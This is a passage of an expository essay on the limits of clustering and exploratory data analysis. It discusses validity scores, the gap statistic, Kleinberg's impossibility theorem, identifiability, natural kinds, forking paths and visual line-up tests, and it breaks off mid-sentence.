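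The variance ratio is high when the members of each group lie close to a common centre, and the trees in a row don't. Hennig (2015), in *Clustering strategy and method selection*, says that k-means likewise penalises large distances within groups heavily, gives little weight to gaps between groups and tends to produce groups of similar size. The variance ratio therefore gives little independent check on a k-means result. *Mixed Data Clustering Survey and Challenges* (2025) lists a bias towards convex clusters, meaning ones without bends or hollows, as a drawback of the silhouette, the variance ratio and the Davies–Bouldin index. *Composite Silhouette* (2026) adds that differences in density and especially in group size can distort the silhouette. Density-based scores suit the rows of trees because they favour crowded regions with emptier space between them, but they too depend on an assumption,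 that a group is a crowded region.

The largest recent test of internal clustering scores is *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* (Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski, 2025). It used 16,177 artificial datasets with known groups and clustered each with eight algorithms, varying the number of groups. Each of 26 scores was counted as right when the grouping with the best score was also the closest match to the true groups. The silhouette was right in 57.2% of cases, the variance ratio in 57.1% and the worst score in 14.2%. On an older and simpler collection of datasets, the variance ratio was right in 83.2% of cases.

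Those figures come from rather favourable conditions. Simpson and colleagues had already dropped the 11.5% of cases in which no candidate grouping matched the true one with an adjusted Rand index above 0.6. On that index, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. All the groups were roughly round, which suits the traditional scores. And the datasets had groups by construction, so the benchmark can't measure how often a high score would mislead someone whose data have no groups.

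The benchmark shows that the best score depends on the algorithm and on properties of the data, such as how much the groups overlap. An analyst knows which algorithm she used, but Simpson and colleagues point out that the number of dimensions is the only property they studied that she can observe directly in unlabelled data. To choose the right score, she would need to know something about the groups she hoped to discover.

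### The gap statistic

Evenly spread data also produce the figure of 75%, so that figure alone is not evidence of groups. An analyst could work out what result her method gives on data without groups, then check whether her real data give a better one. A null model is an explicit description of how the data would look if the claimed structure were absent.

Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, turned this idea into a procedure, the gap statistic. It works with any clustering method:

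1. Cluster the real data into k groups, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and record the SSE each time. Call it W_k.
2. Generate B artificial datasets of the same size, usually with points spread evenly over a box that just contains the real data.
3. Cluster each artificial dataset in the same way and record its W*_k.
4. Compute Gap(k) = average of log W*_k − log W_k.
5. Compute the simulation error s_k, which is the standard deviation of log W*_k multiplied by √(1 + 1/B).
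6. Choose the smallest k for which Gap(k) ≥ Gap(k+1) − s_(k+1).

A large gap means the real data are more tightly grouped than evenly spread data would be. Since step 1 includes k = 1, the procedure can return a single group.

On the evenly spread patients, W₁ is about 83.3 and W₂ about 20.8. The artificial datasets are also spread evenly over the line, so their figures differ only by chance. The gap is therefore close to 0 for every k, and the rule usually stops at one group. In roughly one sample out of five, however, Gap(2) exceeds Gap(1) by more than s₂ and the rule goes past one group, because it allows only one standard error for chance.

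Now suppose that half the patients have values between 0 and 0.2 and the other half between 0.8 and 1. Then Gap(1) is about −0.67, Gap(2) is 1.83 and Gap(3) is 1.49, so the rule correctly returns two groups.

Tibshirani and colleagues found that the gap statistic usually outperformed other methods in their simulations, but it did worse in later tests. It failed to recognise Schubert's evenly spread points in two dimensions as ungrouped, and on his harder datasets its answer changed from run to run. It can also miss real groups. In *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function*, Mohajer, Englmeier and Schmid (2011) simulated two round groups whose centres were five standard deviations apart, with 1,530 points in all. When one group was eight times as large as the other, the procedure returned one group. They calculated that for groups this far apart, it fails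 once one is about six times as large as the other. In another simulation, with two groups measured on 100 variables, the gap kept rising as k increased, so the rule never selected a number of groups.

Merigo, Anfossi and Chicco (2026), in *The Gap Statistic can be misleading*, object to comparing the data with points spread evenly over a box. They consider points on the outlines of two squares placed side by side, one side-length apart. K-means separates the squares perfectly, yet Gap(2) is negative, about −0.11 calculated from their formulas. Many people read a negative value as a sign of overlapping groups or outliers. Here it is negative because points spread evenly over half of the box, which includes the empty space between the squares, are on average 0.66 side-lengths apart, while points on the outline of one square are 0.74 apart.

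This is a good argument against interpreting the sign of the gap, but a weaker one against the procedure, which compares the gap at one k with the gap at the next. For the same two squares, Gap(1) is about −0.24, which is lower than Gap(2), so with enough points the rule would still select two groups rather than one.

### Which kind of "no groups"?

The gap statistic compares the data with points spread evenly over a box, which is only one kind of data without groups. Other data without groups can look very different.

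Suppose two laboratories measure each of the 1,000 patients on the line and agree perfectly. Every patient now has the same number in two columns, so on a plot the patients lie along the diagonal of a square. They still have no groups, but the artificial points now fill the whole square. Splitting the square in half reduces the average squared distance only from 1/6 to 5/48, whereas splitting the diagonal in half reduces it to 1/24. Gap(1) is 0 and Gap(2) is ln 2.5, or about 0.92, which is far more than chance would produce. The gap keeps rising as k increases. The procedure has correctly detected that the patients aren't spread evenly over a square, but this isn't evidence of groups.

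A standard fix is to turn the box so that it lines up with the data's principal axes, the directions in which the data vary most. R Documentation's *clusGap* describes a function in the statistical language R that does this by default. The box then shrinks to the diagonal itself, and the gap returns to about 0.

Aligning the box with the principal axes does not help when the data follow a curve. Suppose a hormone rises and then falls with age, so that patients are spread evenly along a half-circle on the plot. The box around the half-circle is already aligned, and most of it is empty. Gap(1) is about −0.36 and Gap(2) about −0.13. With 1,000 patients, this rise of 0.23 is around ten times the simulation error, so the rule chooses at least two groups, although the patients form one unbroken arc. An analyst could build a null model for arcs, but it would fail on some other shape without groups.

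Hennig and Lin (2015), in *Flexible parametric bootstrap for testing homogeneity against clustering*, point out that rejecting a simple null model often isn't evidence of clustering, because data can contain other kinds of structure. They propose that researchers write a null model for each dataset that keeps all the structure except the groups. One of their examples uses the methadone doses that patients took over 180 days. A patient's dose on one day is related to the dose on the day before, so the null model must include that dependence. Another example concerns which snail species live on which Aegean islands, and its null model allows for neighbouring regions being alike.

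The researchers then estimate the null model from the real data, simulate m datasets from it, and cluster and score each one exactly as they did the real data. If A of the simulated datasets score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

p = (A + 1) / (m + 1)

If none of 99 simulated datasets reaches the real score, p is 0.01. Researchers can also use the simulations to choose k. For each k, they subtract the average simulated score from the real one and divide by the standard deviation of the simulated scores, then choose the k with the largest result. This would correct for the silhouette score's tendency to be highest at two groups on the evenly spread line, since the simulated scores would have the same tendency.

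The null model has to come from the researchers' own idea of what the data would look like without groups. Resampling the real cases to make new datasets is a popular shortcut, but it doesn't work because any groups in the real data will also appear in the resampled data, so the comparison will show nothing unusual.

If the real score is no higher than the simulated ones, the researchers have found no evidence of the kind of groups their score measures. If it is higher, how much this shows depends on how good the null model was. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015) discusses this kind of test and calls rejecting a straw-man null model "easy and not informative".

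Hennig and Lin's third example shows how much judgment it takes to choose a null model. They used a 2007 survey of 17,430 Americans, covering savings, income, education, occupation and housing, to ask whether there are separate social classes or a continuous range that researchers divide up for convenience. Such variables tend to rise together, and k-means would split the range into richer and poorer groups just as it split the line. Hennig and Lin want the null model to include this dependence, because a continuous range from poor to rich has no boundaries in it. A sociologist who thinks the dependence is what makes a class society might leave it out. The same data could then be evidence of classes under the sociologist's null model but not under Hennig and Lin's.

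## Do the data alone determine one correct description?

Two analysts who cluster the same patients with different methods often get different groups. A method that was best for all data would settle the disagreement, but *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (Kleinberg, 2002) lists three simple properties one might want in such a method and proves that no method has all three.

### Three requirements that conflict

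For Kleinberg, a clustering method takes a table with the distance between every pair of cases and returns one division of the cases into groups. The distances can be any positive numbers. He considered three requirements:

- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number doesn't change the groups.
- Richness: for every possible division of the cases, there is some table of distances for which the method returns it.
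- Consistency: if the distances within the returned groups shrink or stay the same, and the distances between groups grow or stay the same, the method returns the same groups again.

Scale invariance covers only changes that multiply all distances by the same factor, such as a switch from kilometres to miles. It doesn't cover the doctor's conversion of a single column to mmol/L, so k-means could regroup her patients and still be scale-invariant in Kleinberg's sense. Richness excludes any method that always returns two groups. Consistency is meant to ensure that stronger evidence for a grouping doesn't overturn it.

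The contradiction takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose some method met all three requirements.

1. By richness, there is a table d₀ for which the method puts every case in a group of its own, and a table d₁ for which it puts all the cases in one group.
2. Multiply every entry of d₁ by a number β, chosen so large that each distance in βd₁ is at least as big as the matching distance in d₀. By scale invariance, the method returns one group for βd₁.
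3. Now start from d₀, where every case is alone. Every distance is then a distance between groups, and going from d₀ to βd₁ only stretches distances. By consistency, the method returns separate cases for βd₁.

It can't return both, so no such method exists.

Suppose a method puts three patients in separate clusters when the distances between them are 2, 3 and 4, and in one cluster when all three distances are 1. Multiplying the second set of distances by 4 gives 4, 4 and 4. Scale invariance then requires the method to keep the patients together, but consistency requires it to keep them apart, because each distance is at least as large as the corresponding one in the first set.

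### Giving up one requirement at a time

Any two of the requirements are compatible. Kleinberg showed this with single linkage, a form of hierarchical clustering that links pairs of cases from closest to farthest. Cases belong to the same group if a chain of links connects them. The groups depend on when the linking stops, and Kleinberg gave three stopping rules, each satisfying a different pair of requirements.

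| Stop when | Scale invariance | Richness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| k groups remain | yes | no | yes |
| the next link would be longer than a fixed distance r | no | yes | yes |
| the next link would be longer than a fixed fraction α of the largest distance | yes | yes | no |

Three villages lie on a straight road, at 0, 1 and 4 km. If linking stops at two groups, the first two villages are together and the third is alone, whatever the unit of distance. This rule can never return three separate villages, though. Linking only villages no more than r = 2 apart gives the same two groups in kilometres. If somebody records the distances in metres and leaves r at 2, no villages link.

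With α = ½ the limit is half of the largest distance, so the unit doesn't matter. The online notes *Kleinberg's Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* show how this rule breaks consistency. If three villages are each 1 km from the other two, the limit is 0.5 km and they all stay separate. If two of them are then moved until they are 2 km apart, with each still 1 km from the third, the limit rises to 1 km and all three join into one group, even though only a distance between groups has grown.

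Which requirement to give up depends on what the analyst knows and needs. If laboratory error alone can make two blood sugar readings differ by 5 mg/dL, the doctor has a good reason to choose a fixed distance r and loses nothing by violating scale invariance. A hospital with two clinics needs k = 2, so it does not need richness.

The theorem rules out a clustering method that has all three properties across every possible table of distances. It doesn't show that clustering is impossible, that the groups in a particular dataset are unreal, or that all groupings are equally good. The proof doesn't involve samples, populations or causes, and it doesn't assume that there is a true grouping to find.

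The three requirements are also not a reliable guide to which methods are useful. *On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm* (Kłopotek and Kłopotek, 2018) points out that k-means, one of the most widely used methods, fails two of them. It isn't rich, because it always returns k groups, and Kleinberg had shown that it isn't consistent. *How To Overcome Richness Axiom Fallacy* (Kłopotek and Kłopotek, 2022) constructs an absurd method that meets two of the requirements, scale-invariance and richness. It divides the smallest distance in the table by the largest and uses this ratio to look up an answer in a numbered list of all possible groupings.

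### Three ways around the theorem

Critics have mostly objected to consistency. Kłopotek and Kłopotek (2022) give an example with points from eight bell-shaped clouds. K-means with eight groups explained 94% of the variance, and the gain from seven groups to eight was about eight times the gain from eight to nine. They then moved the clouds apart in a way that consistency allows. Two groups now explained 78% of the variance, up from about 50%, and the ratio of successive gains was highest at two groups, with a smaller peak at four. The new plot visibly has two clumps, each made of smaller clouds. Yet a consistent method that returned eight groups before the change would still have to return eight.

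The conflict remains even if consistency is weakened so that only distances between groups may change, because the proof above never shrinks a distance. Kleinberg found weaker requirements that can be met together. The method is allowed to split its earlier groups further after the distances change, and it is no longer required to be able to put every case in its own group. Some versions of single linkage meet these requirements along with scale invariance.

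In 2008, Shai Ben-David and Margareta Ackerman proposed another solution, which is to place the requirements on a score for groupings instead of on the method. Consistency then means that a grouping's score never falls when its groups tighten or move apart. The Dunn index, an old internal score, meets all the new requirements, so they are compatible. It is the smallest distance between cases in different groups divided by the largest distance between cases in the same group. It applies to groupings with at least two groups, at least one of which has more than one member.

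- Multiplying all distances by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged.
- Shrinking distances within groups and stretching distances between them can't lower it.
- Any such grouping can have the best score. Set all distances within its groups to 1 and all distances between them to 10, and it scores 10. Any other grouping either separates two cases that are 1 apart or joins two that are 10 apart, and scores at most 1.

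The contradiction disappears because the change may raise another grouping's score even more, making that grouping the best one. In the example of the eight clouds, the groupings into eight and into two could both score higher than before. But many scoring methods meet these requirements, and an analyst still has to choose one.

Hierarchical clustering is a third option, since a tree can contain both the eight clouds and the two clumps. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, restated Kleinberg's requirements for methods that return a tree of nested groups. Richness now means that for every grouping, there is a table whose tree contains all the groups in that grouping. Consistency means that if a tree contains a grouping, and the groups in it tighten or move apart, the new tree also contains that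 grouping. They also require that the order of the cases not affect the result.

Single linkage meets all of these if it makes tied links simultaneously. A group appears in its tree exactly when some distance is long enough to chain all its members together but too short to link any of them to an outsider. Moving the members closer together and outsiders farther away therefore can't remove the group from the tree. The impossibility proof doesn't work for trees because every tree contains both the separate cases, as its leaves, and the whole set, as its root.

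But Kuroda and colleagues prove that infinitely many methods meet the requirements and that some of these return trees that contradict each other, so the requirements don't determine one correct tree. All methods that meet the requirements agree on groups that are far enough apart relative to their size. The familiar alternatives to single linkage, such as average linkage, don't meet the requirements even when they handle ties the same way.

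### Hidden factors that no amount of data can pin down

An analyst may believe that a few hidden causes produced the measurements and want to recover those causes. Even if the causes exist, the data may not be enough to identify them.

Suppose two hidden factors, say inflammation Z₁ and frailty Z₂, affect two laboratory tests. Both factors are independent standard normal variables, so each follows a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1. The test results, measured from their averages, are

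X₁ = Z₁ + Z₂ and X₂ = Z₂ − Z₁

A colleague has a different theory. She thinks that there are two independent standard normal factors U₁ and U₂, and that each test reflects only one of them:

X₁ = √2 · U₁ and X₂ = √2 · U₂

In both theories, X₁ and X₂ are independent normal variables with variance 2, so every possible set of test results is equally probable under either theory. The two would therefore score the same on held-out patients, however many there were. But under the first theory, a drug that lowers inflammation would change both test results, while under the second, a drug that acts on one factor would change only one.

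The colleague's factors are the first two after a rotation by 45 degrees. For any angle θ, let

U₁ = Z₁ cos θ + Z₂ sin θ

U₂ = −Z₁ sin θ + Z₂ cos θ

Each has variance cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, and their covariance is −cos θ sin θ + sin θ cos θ = 0. Since they are jointly normal, they are again independent standard normals. On a plot, the patients' values form a round cloud, which looks the same from every direction, because the density

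(1/2π) · exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

depends only on the distance from the centre. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it, so that enough data would settle its value. In this example the spread of the cloud is identifiable but the directions of the factors are not.

Principal component analysis often returns definite axes, but only because it looks for the directions with the most variance, and hidden causes needn't lie along those. In this example the variance is the same in all directions, so the method doesn't pick out any axes either.

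### Assumptions and data that help

If the hidden factors aren't normal, the axes can become identifiable. Suppose Z₁ and Z₂ are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so that the patients fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond, and the rotated factors are no longer independent, because U₁ reaches its maximum of √2 only when Z₁ and Z₂ are both 1, and then U₂ must be 0. An analyst who assumes independent factors can therefore reject the rotated axes. Independent component analysis is based on this idea, and Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that it recovers the factors, apart from order, sign and scale, if they combine linearly and at most one is normal.

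Without the assumption that the factors combine linearly, the problem returns for every distribution. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved this in 2019 for disentangled representations, the machine-learning term for lists of numbers in which each number stands for one factor, such as the colour or position of an object in a photograph. They showed that for any two or more independent factors with a joint density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations give new factors that have exactly the same joint distribution, although each new factor depends on all the old ones almost everywhere.

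For two factors, the transformation replaces each factor's value with its percentile, converts the percentile to the matching value on a standard bell curve, rotates the pair of values, and converts back. A photograph at the 50th percentile for colour and the 84th for position has bell-curve values of 0 and about 1. Rotating by 45 degrees gives 0.71 for both, so the photograph is at the 76th percentile on both new factors. Each new factor mixes colour with position, but anyone who knows only the distribution of photographs would have no reason to prefer the old pair.

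Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. The random starting point and the settings affected the results more than the choice of method did, and they found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. Despite the theorem, a method may still succeed if it has a built-in preference that happens to suit the data, but the analyst can't tell whether it does without labels. Sparse autoencoders raise similar doubts, because two trained on the same language model can learn different lists of directions.

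A different kind of data can help where more of the same data can't. In the example of the two laboratory tests, suppose a second ward has patients whose inflammation varies more, with variance 4 instead of 1. If the first theory is right, X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of −0.6 in that ward. If the colleague's theory is right and her factors are independent in each ward, the correlation is 0 in both. Paired measurements also help. If the doctor tests patients before and after a treatment that she knows acts on only one factor, both tests change under the first theory, but only one changes under the second. Researchers have proved identifiability results for nonlinear models using both kinds of information, and a few labelled cases can serve the same purpose. In each case the analyst adds an assumption, such as that the factors affect the tests in the same way in both wards.

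Groups can become identifiable in the same way. If a population is a mixture of several bell curves, its overall distribution determines the average, spread and share of each one. An analyst with enough data can recover these, though she may be unable to tell which curve a particular patient came from. But the curves needn't correspond to groups of patients, as they didn't in the earlier example of blood sugar readings with a long tail.

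### Correct for a purpose or correct about the world

Writers on clustering disagree about what settles the description if the data don't. Von Luxburg and colleagues hold that clusterings need different tests for different uses. They think it would be more fruitful for researchers to draw up a taxonomy of clustering problems than to look for an algorithm that is optimal in every domain. Kleinberg's theorem partly supports their view, since each of his three stopping rules is sensible for some uses.

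Hennig goes further in *What are the true clusters?* (2015), arguing that what counts as a true cluster depends on the context and the aim of the clustering, so researchers should state their aims and requirements openly. Once the doctor has decided that she wants groups of patients with similar blood sugar, the data can still show that a proposed group is a bad one, so the result isn't arbitrary. Hennig also accepts that people seem unable to avoid some distinctions, whatever their aims. A researcher could still abuse his approach by choosing the aim after seeing the groups, so the aim has to come first, like the question in Tukey's confirmatory work.

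Many scientists hope that their groups are natural kinds, which are groupings that reflect how the world is organised and not just what people find useful. Chemical elements are the usual example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* describes philosophers' disputes over whether natural kinds have essences and whether they are anything more than clusters of properties. But most philosophers would expect a natural kind to support predictions about properties beyond those used to define it.

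The choice of measurements can change which clusters an algorithm finds. A clustering algorithm will group a whale with a shark if it is given data on body shape and habitat, but with a bat if the data are on blood temperature, breathing and milk. The algorithm works equally well in both cases, but biologists prefer the second grouping because whales and bats share an ancestor that sharks don't, and because they have many other features in common, such as three small bones in the middle ear.

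*Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds* (Mollema, 2024) describes a 2023 debate between the philosophers David Watson and Tom Sterkenburg about how much credit clustering algorithms deserve. Watson claimed that people learn to identify natural kinds through clustering algorithms "or something very much like them". He didn't think natural kinds are just whatever such algorithms would find under ideal conditions, since some kinds may be impossible to compute. He also thought groupings at different levels of detail can each be the right answer to a different question.

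Sterkenburg objected that an algorithm needs a measure of distance before it can start, and that the choice of distance and data, rather than the algorithm, may mostly determine the result, as with the whale. He also objected that clustering algorithms, unlike supervised ones, have no clear criterion of success or guarantee of meeting it. He cited Kleinberg's theorem in support and concluded that there is no principled basis for thinking that these algorithms tend to find natural groupings.

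Watson (2023) clarified in *Reply to Tom Sterkenburg's Commentary* that he meant clustering algorithms, or something like them, are an essential part of any attempt to identify natural kinds. He agreed that not every algorithm finds them. He also argued that the choice of distance measure is part of the method, since supervised learning needs similar choices, such as a loss function, and nobody concludes from this that its algorithms contribute nothing. He proposed judging success by stability and generalisation to new data.

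Mollema finds Sterkenburg too severe, because an imperfect algorithm can still help scientists approximate natural kinds. Mollema also finds Watson too generous, because the phrase "something very much like them" could cover almost any human sorting of things by likeness, and everyday categories needn't match natural kinds. What people call water, for example, usually contains much besides H₂O. Mollema would have Watson drop the word "natural" and claim only that clustering identifies kinds. *Does clustering identify natural kinds?*, a short blog post from the Stuttgart supercomputing centre HLRS, suggests that the algorithm constructs clusters and somebody else has to match them to natural kinds.

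Sterkenburg is right that there is no general guarantee, although Kleinberg's theorem is weak support for this. A method might violate one of the theorem's requirements on some strange table of distances and still find the kinds in every dataset that biologists collect. A stronger reason is that no formula like Hoeffding's bound gives the distance between the doctor's clusters and the natural kinds. Watson's criteria don't supply one, because splitting an evenly spread line at 0.5 would also be stable and generalise to new patients. But a method without a guarantee can still be right, and Watson's restated claim conflicts with Sterkenburg's argument only on the suggestion that the algorithm contributes little.

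### Is a grouping without labels more objective?

Unsupervised methods may seem more trustworthy than supervised ones because nobody specifies in advance what they should find. Watson gives the strongest kind of example for this view. Suppose an algorithm clusters people by gene activity, and the clusters turn out to separate those who received a treatment from those who didn't. He considers this arguably better evidence that the treatment affects the genes than a supervised analysis designed to separate the two groups.

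A match between clusters and treatment groups can be strong evidence that the treatment had an effect. With 10 treated and 10 untreated people, there are 92,378 ways to divide the 20 into two groups of 10, so if the treatment had no effect, the chance of an exact match would be 1 in 92,378. But this evidence depends on comparing the clusters with a record of who was treated, and that record is a set of labels. A supervised rule tested on held-out people would provide the same sort of evidence. It could also detect an effect that the clustering misses, since the largest differences in gene activity may come from something else, such as sex or the laboratory that processed the samples.

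In *Is Unsupervised Clustering Somehow Truer?* (2024), Søgaard examines two arguments that philosophers have made for clustering over supervised classification. The "No-Bias Argument" is that clustering is better justified because classification is more biased. The "Simplicity-Truth Argument" relies on a special role for simplicity in clustering. Søgaard calls both arguments fallacious and concludes that classification is at least as justified as clustering.

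The doctor's groupings support his point about bias, since somebody chose the columns, units, distance measure and number of groups. The labels in supervised learning also depend on human choices, but the analyst can at least count errors against them.

The colleague's theory of the two laboratory tests is simpler, since each test depends on one factor instead of two. If the other theory is true, choosing the simpler one leads to the wrong answer, and more test results of the same kind would not correct it. *Finding True Clusters* (2020) argues that paying attention to simplicity helps analysts find out which geometrical shapes the data contain, even though simplicity is not itself a sign of truth. An analyst could be right about the shapes and still not know whether they correspond to natural kinds.

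When supervised and unsupervised methods disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is right. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* reports on three datasets of emotion-labeled cases, each with a different kind of measurement. Supervised methods predicted the labels better than chance in all three, but the unsupervised clusters didn't consistently match the labels in any of them. Above-chance prediction shows only that the measurements carry some information about the labels. Perhaps the categories are real and the clustering picked up other differences, or perhaps the categories don't divide the data in any natural way. The researchers couldn't determine what the clusters represented because the datasets weren't designed for that purpose.

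Sceptics make the opposite objection, that unsupervised methods merely return the analyst's assumptions. The first of Watson's three answers is that the methods are fast enough, and work at a large enough scale, to reveal patterns nobody expected. This seems right. The market researchers in the shopping-mall survey chose the questions and the search procedure, but they could hardly have written down the 6,288 rules in advance, and different customers would have produced different rules.

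Watson's second answer is that analysts could design a distance measure to produce any grouping they liked, but in practice they use a few standard ones, and critics would easily spot a contrived one. This answer is weaker, because the doctor got two conflicting groupings from one standard distance measure. Watson accepts that several plausible groupings usually remain, and he compares them to rival theories that fit the evidence equally well.

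The third answer is that scientists don't rely on clustering alone. Cancer researchers who find possible tumour subtypes often check whether patients in different groups survive for different lengths of time. Sterkenburg also accepts this, but thinks it shows that much of the researchers' work happens outside the algorithm. The survival times can be evidence against the subtypes because the algorithm didn't use them to form the groups.

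## Can the data that suggested a pattern also test it?

Suppose a doctor takes 20 measurements from each of 100 patients, and none of the 20 is related to any other. She calculates the correlation for every pair, along with its p-value, the probability of a correlation at least that strong if the two measurements were unrelated. There are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, so at the usual 5% level she should expect 190 × 0.05 = 9.5 of them to look significant. If she publishes only the strongest correlation and doesn't mention the other 189, her readers will think they have evidence that those two measurements are related.

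This is the problem of multiple comparisons, and the number of comparisons can grow much faster than it does with correlations. Shops search their till records for association rules, such as "baskets with bread and butter tend to contain jam". Analysts describe a rule with three numbers:

- Support is the share of all baskets that contain every item in the rule.
- Confidence is the share of baskets with bread and butter that also contain jam.
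- Lift is the confidence divided by the share of all baskets that contain jam. A lift of 1 means that bread and butter make jam no more likely than usual.

The income rule from the shopping-mall survey, with its confidence of 80.8% and lift of 2.13, had a support of about 13%.

If a shop sells ten items, each can be on the left of a rule, on the right, or absent, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 arrangements. At least one side is empty in 2,047 of these, leaving 57,002 possible rules. Suppose the shop has 1,000 baskets and each item appears in a tenth of them, independently of the others. There are 360 rules with two items on the left and one on the right, and roughly 15 of them will have a lift of 3 or more by chance alone. Requiring a minimum support would remove many of these, because most flukes come from small groups of baskets, but it would also remove real patterns among rare items.

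An analyst who knows how many tests she has run can correct for them. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%. For 190 pairs the level becomes 0.00026, and with 100 patients a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to pass, instead of 0.20. A less strict correction, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, limits the expected share of false findings among those she reports. She sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × rank / 190, and reports that correlation and all those ranked before it.

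### One test, many possible tests

Both corrections need a list of the tests. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) argues that researchers can have the same problem after running only one test.

Suppose the doctor compares a drug with a placebo. She looks at the results for men and for women, sees that the difference is larger among the women, and tests only the women. If the drug does nothing, the result for each sex has a 5% chance of being significant, and she will report a success if the stronger one is. Her false positive rate is therefore 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, even though she ran only one test. If she chose from ten independent comparisons, it would be about 40%.

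Gelman and Loken write the test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for all the choices in the analysis, such as which cases to exclude and which groups to compare. If the researcher settled φ beforehand, the 5% error rate is correct. If she let the data guide her choices, the test is T(y; φ(y)), and its error rate depends on what she would have done with other data. This is true even if her choices aren't self-serving. The web page *the garden of forking paths* describes an example from Rubin (2017), in which a researcher drops a question from a questionnaire if the answers to it fit poorly with the rest in her sample. With another sample, she might have kept it.

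One of Gelman and Loken's cases is a 2013 psychology paper by Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as peak fertility and compared them with all other days. Another paper in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and ignored the rest. Beall and Tracy could also have reported red alone, pink alone, or only one of their two samples, and any of these would have suited their theory. They replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis and had not searched the data for significant results. Gelman and Loken accept this, but argue that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones, and that each choice can seem like the only sensible one to somebody who sees a single dataset.

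A p-value can be invalid because of analyses the researchers never ran, though Gelman and Loken concede that this is somewhat paradoxical. A p-value describes how often a procedure would give such an extreme result in imaginary repetitions of the study, so calculating it requires knowing what the researchers would have done in each repetition.

They have more sympathy for a researcher who says that of course the paper would have been different with different data, since papers should report what turned up. But this researcher has to give up the p-value, and then prior plausibility matters a lot. In a 2011 experiment on extrasensory perception, students guessed the future position of erotic pictures correctly 53.1% of the time, against 50% by chance. Someone who had considered every true success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely would now be more than 99% sure that the rate is above 50%.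 But hardly anyone should start from that assumption, given the long record of failed attempts to demonstrate such powers.

### Finding the real plot among decoys

Pu and Kay (2018), in *The garden of forking paths in visualization*, recall that Tukey called it "destructively foolish" to treat exploratory findings as confirmed. But an analyst who never explores may not know there was something else to find. *Statistical inference for exploratory data analysis and model diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) calls this "missed discovery". One of its examples is a record of the tips left by 244 dining parties. A histogram with bars ten cents wide has peaks at whole and half dollars, which someone who had planned only to test whether larger parties tip more would never have seen.

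The difficulty with plots is that nobody can list in advance everything that might strike a viewer. Buja and colleagues get around this with a procedure modelled on the police line-up:

1. Choose a null model. To test whether two variables are related, for example, shuffle the values of one of them among the cases.
2. Generate 19 datasets from the null model and plot each one in the same way as the real data.
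3. Put the real plot at a random position among the 19 decoys.
4. Ask somebody who hasn't seen the real plot to pick the one that looks most different.

If the real data came from the null model, the viewer would pick the real plot with probability 1/20, so a correct pick has a p-value of 0.05. The p-value is valid whatever the viewer's reason for the pick, even if they can't explain it, so it accounts for every feature that a person could notice.

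The procedure works for an analyst only once per dataset, because afterwards she will recognise the real plot. The size of the line-up also limits how strong the evidence from a single viewer can be. *Map Line-ups* (Wickham, Cook and colleagues, 2014) opens with six maps of cancer deaths in Texas, five of them simulated with no geographical pattern. If a reader picks out the real one, the p-value is still 1/6.

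Using more viewers makes the result depend less on one person's eyesight, but it doesn't add data. Buja and colleagues suggest recruiting several viewers and treating their picks as independent, which gives a p-value of 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3 million, if five viewers all choose the real plot. This is far too small. Even if the real data came from the null model, the real plot would have a 1 in 20 chance of being the oddest of the 20, and five sharp-eyed viewers would then all pick it. Giving each viewer a fresh set of 19 decoys helps, but the real plot would still only need to be the oddest of 96, so the p-value is nearer 0.01.

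*Validation of Visual Statistical Inference, Applied to Linear Models* (Majumder, Hofmann and Cook, 2013) compares line-ups with conventional tests, but the method is most useful where no conventional test exists. Buja and colleagues also propose a procedure, named after the Rorschach inkblot test, in which analysts see only decoys, to find out how often each person sees structure in noise.

Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, had people explore artificial datasets with a visualisation tool and report any insights. The researchers had generated the data, so they knew which relationships were real, and they found that over 60% of the reported insights were false.

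The figure depends on how many real relationships the researchers put in, so it isn't an estimate for visual analysis in general. Suppose that 10 of 100 relationships are real and an analyst finds 8 of them by eye. If she also wrongly accepts 5% of the other 90, about 36% of her findings are false. If she wrongly accepts 13%, about 60% are false. If 50 of the 100 relationships were real, and she still found 80% of them and wrongly accepted 13% of the rest, about 14% of her findings would be false.

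Zgraggen and colleagues then tried two remedies, which gave similar results. One tested each insight on a separate validation dataset. The other used the original data but corrected for every comparison the person had looked at, including those that led to no insight. The second remedy requires software that records what people look at, since they are unlikely to remember it. Showing uncertainty may also help. In *Odds and Insights* (2024), Sarma, Pu and colleagues paid people according to the quality of their decisions in an exploratory task with many comparisons, and found that showing uncertainty led to fewer false discoveries than making no correction.

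### Testing groups on the data that defined them

These corrections don't cover the mistake, mentioned by Buja and colleagues, of finding two clusters in a plot and "confirming" them with a test for a difference between the two. This is an example of double dipping, which means using the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it as if it had been chosen beforehand.

Take 100 patients with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the earlier k-means example, and split them at the middle. The groups average 0.25 and 0.75, and the standard deviation within each is about 0.144. The usual statistic for comparing two averages is

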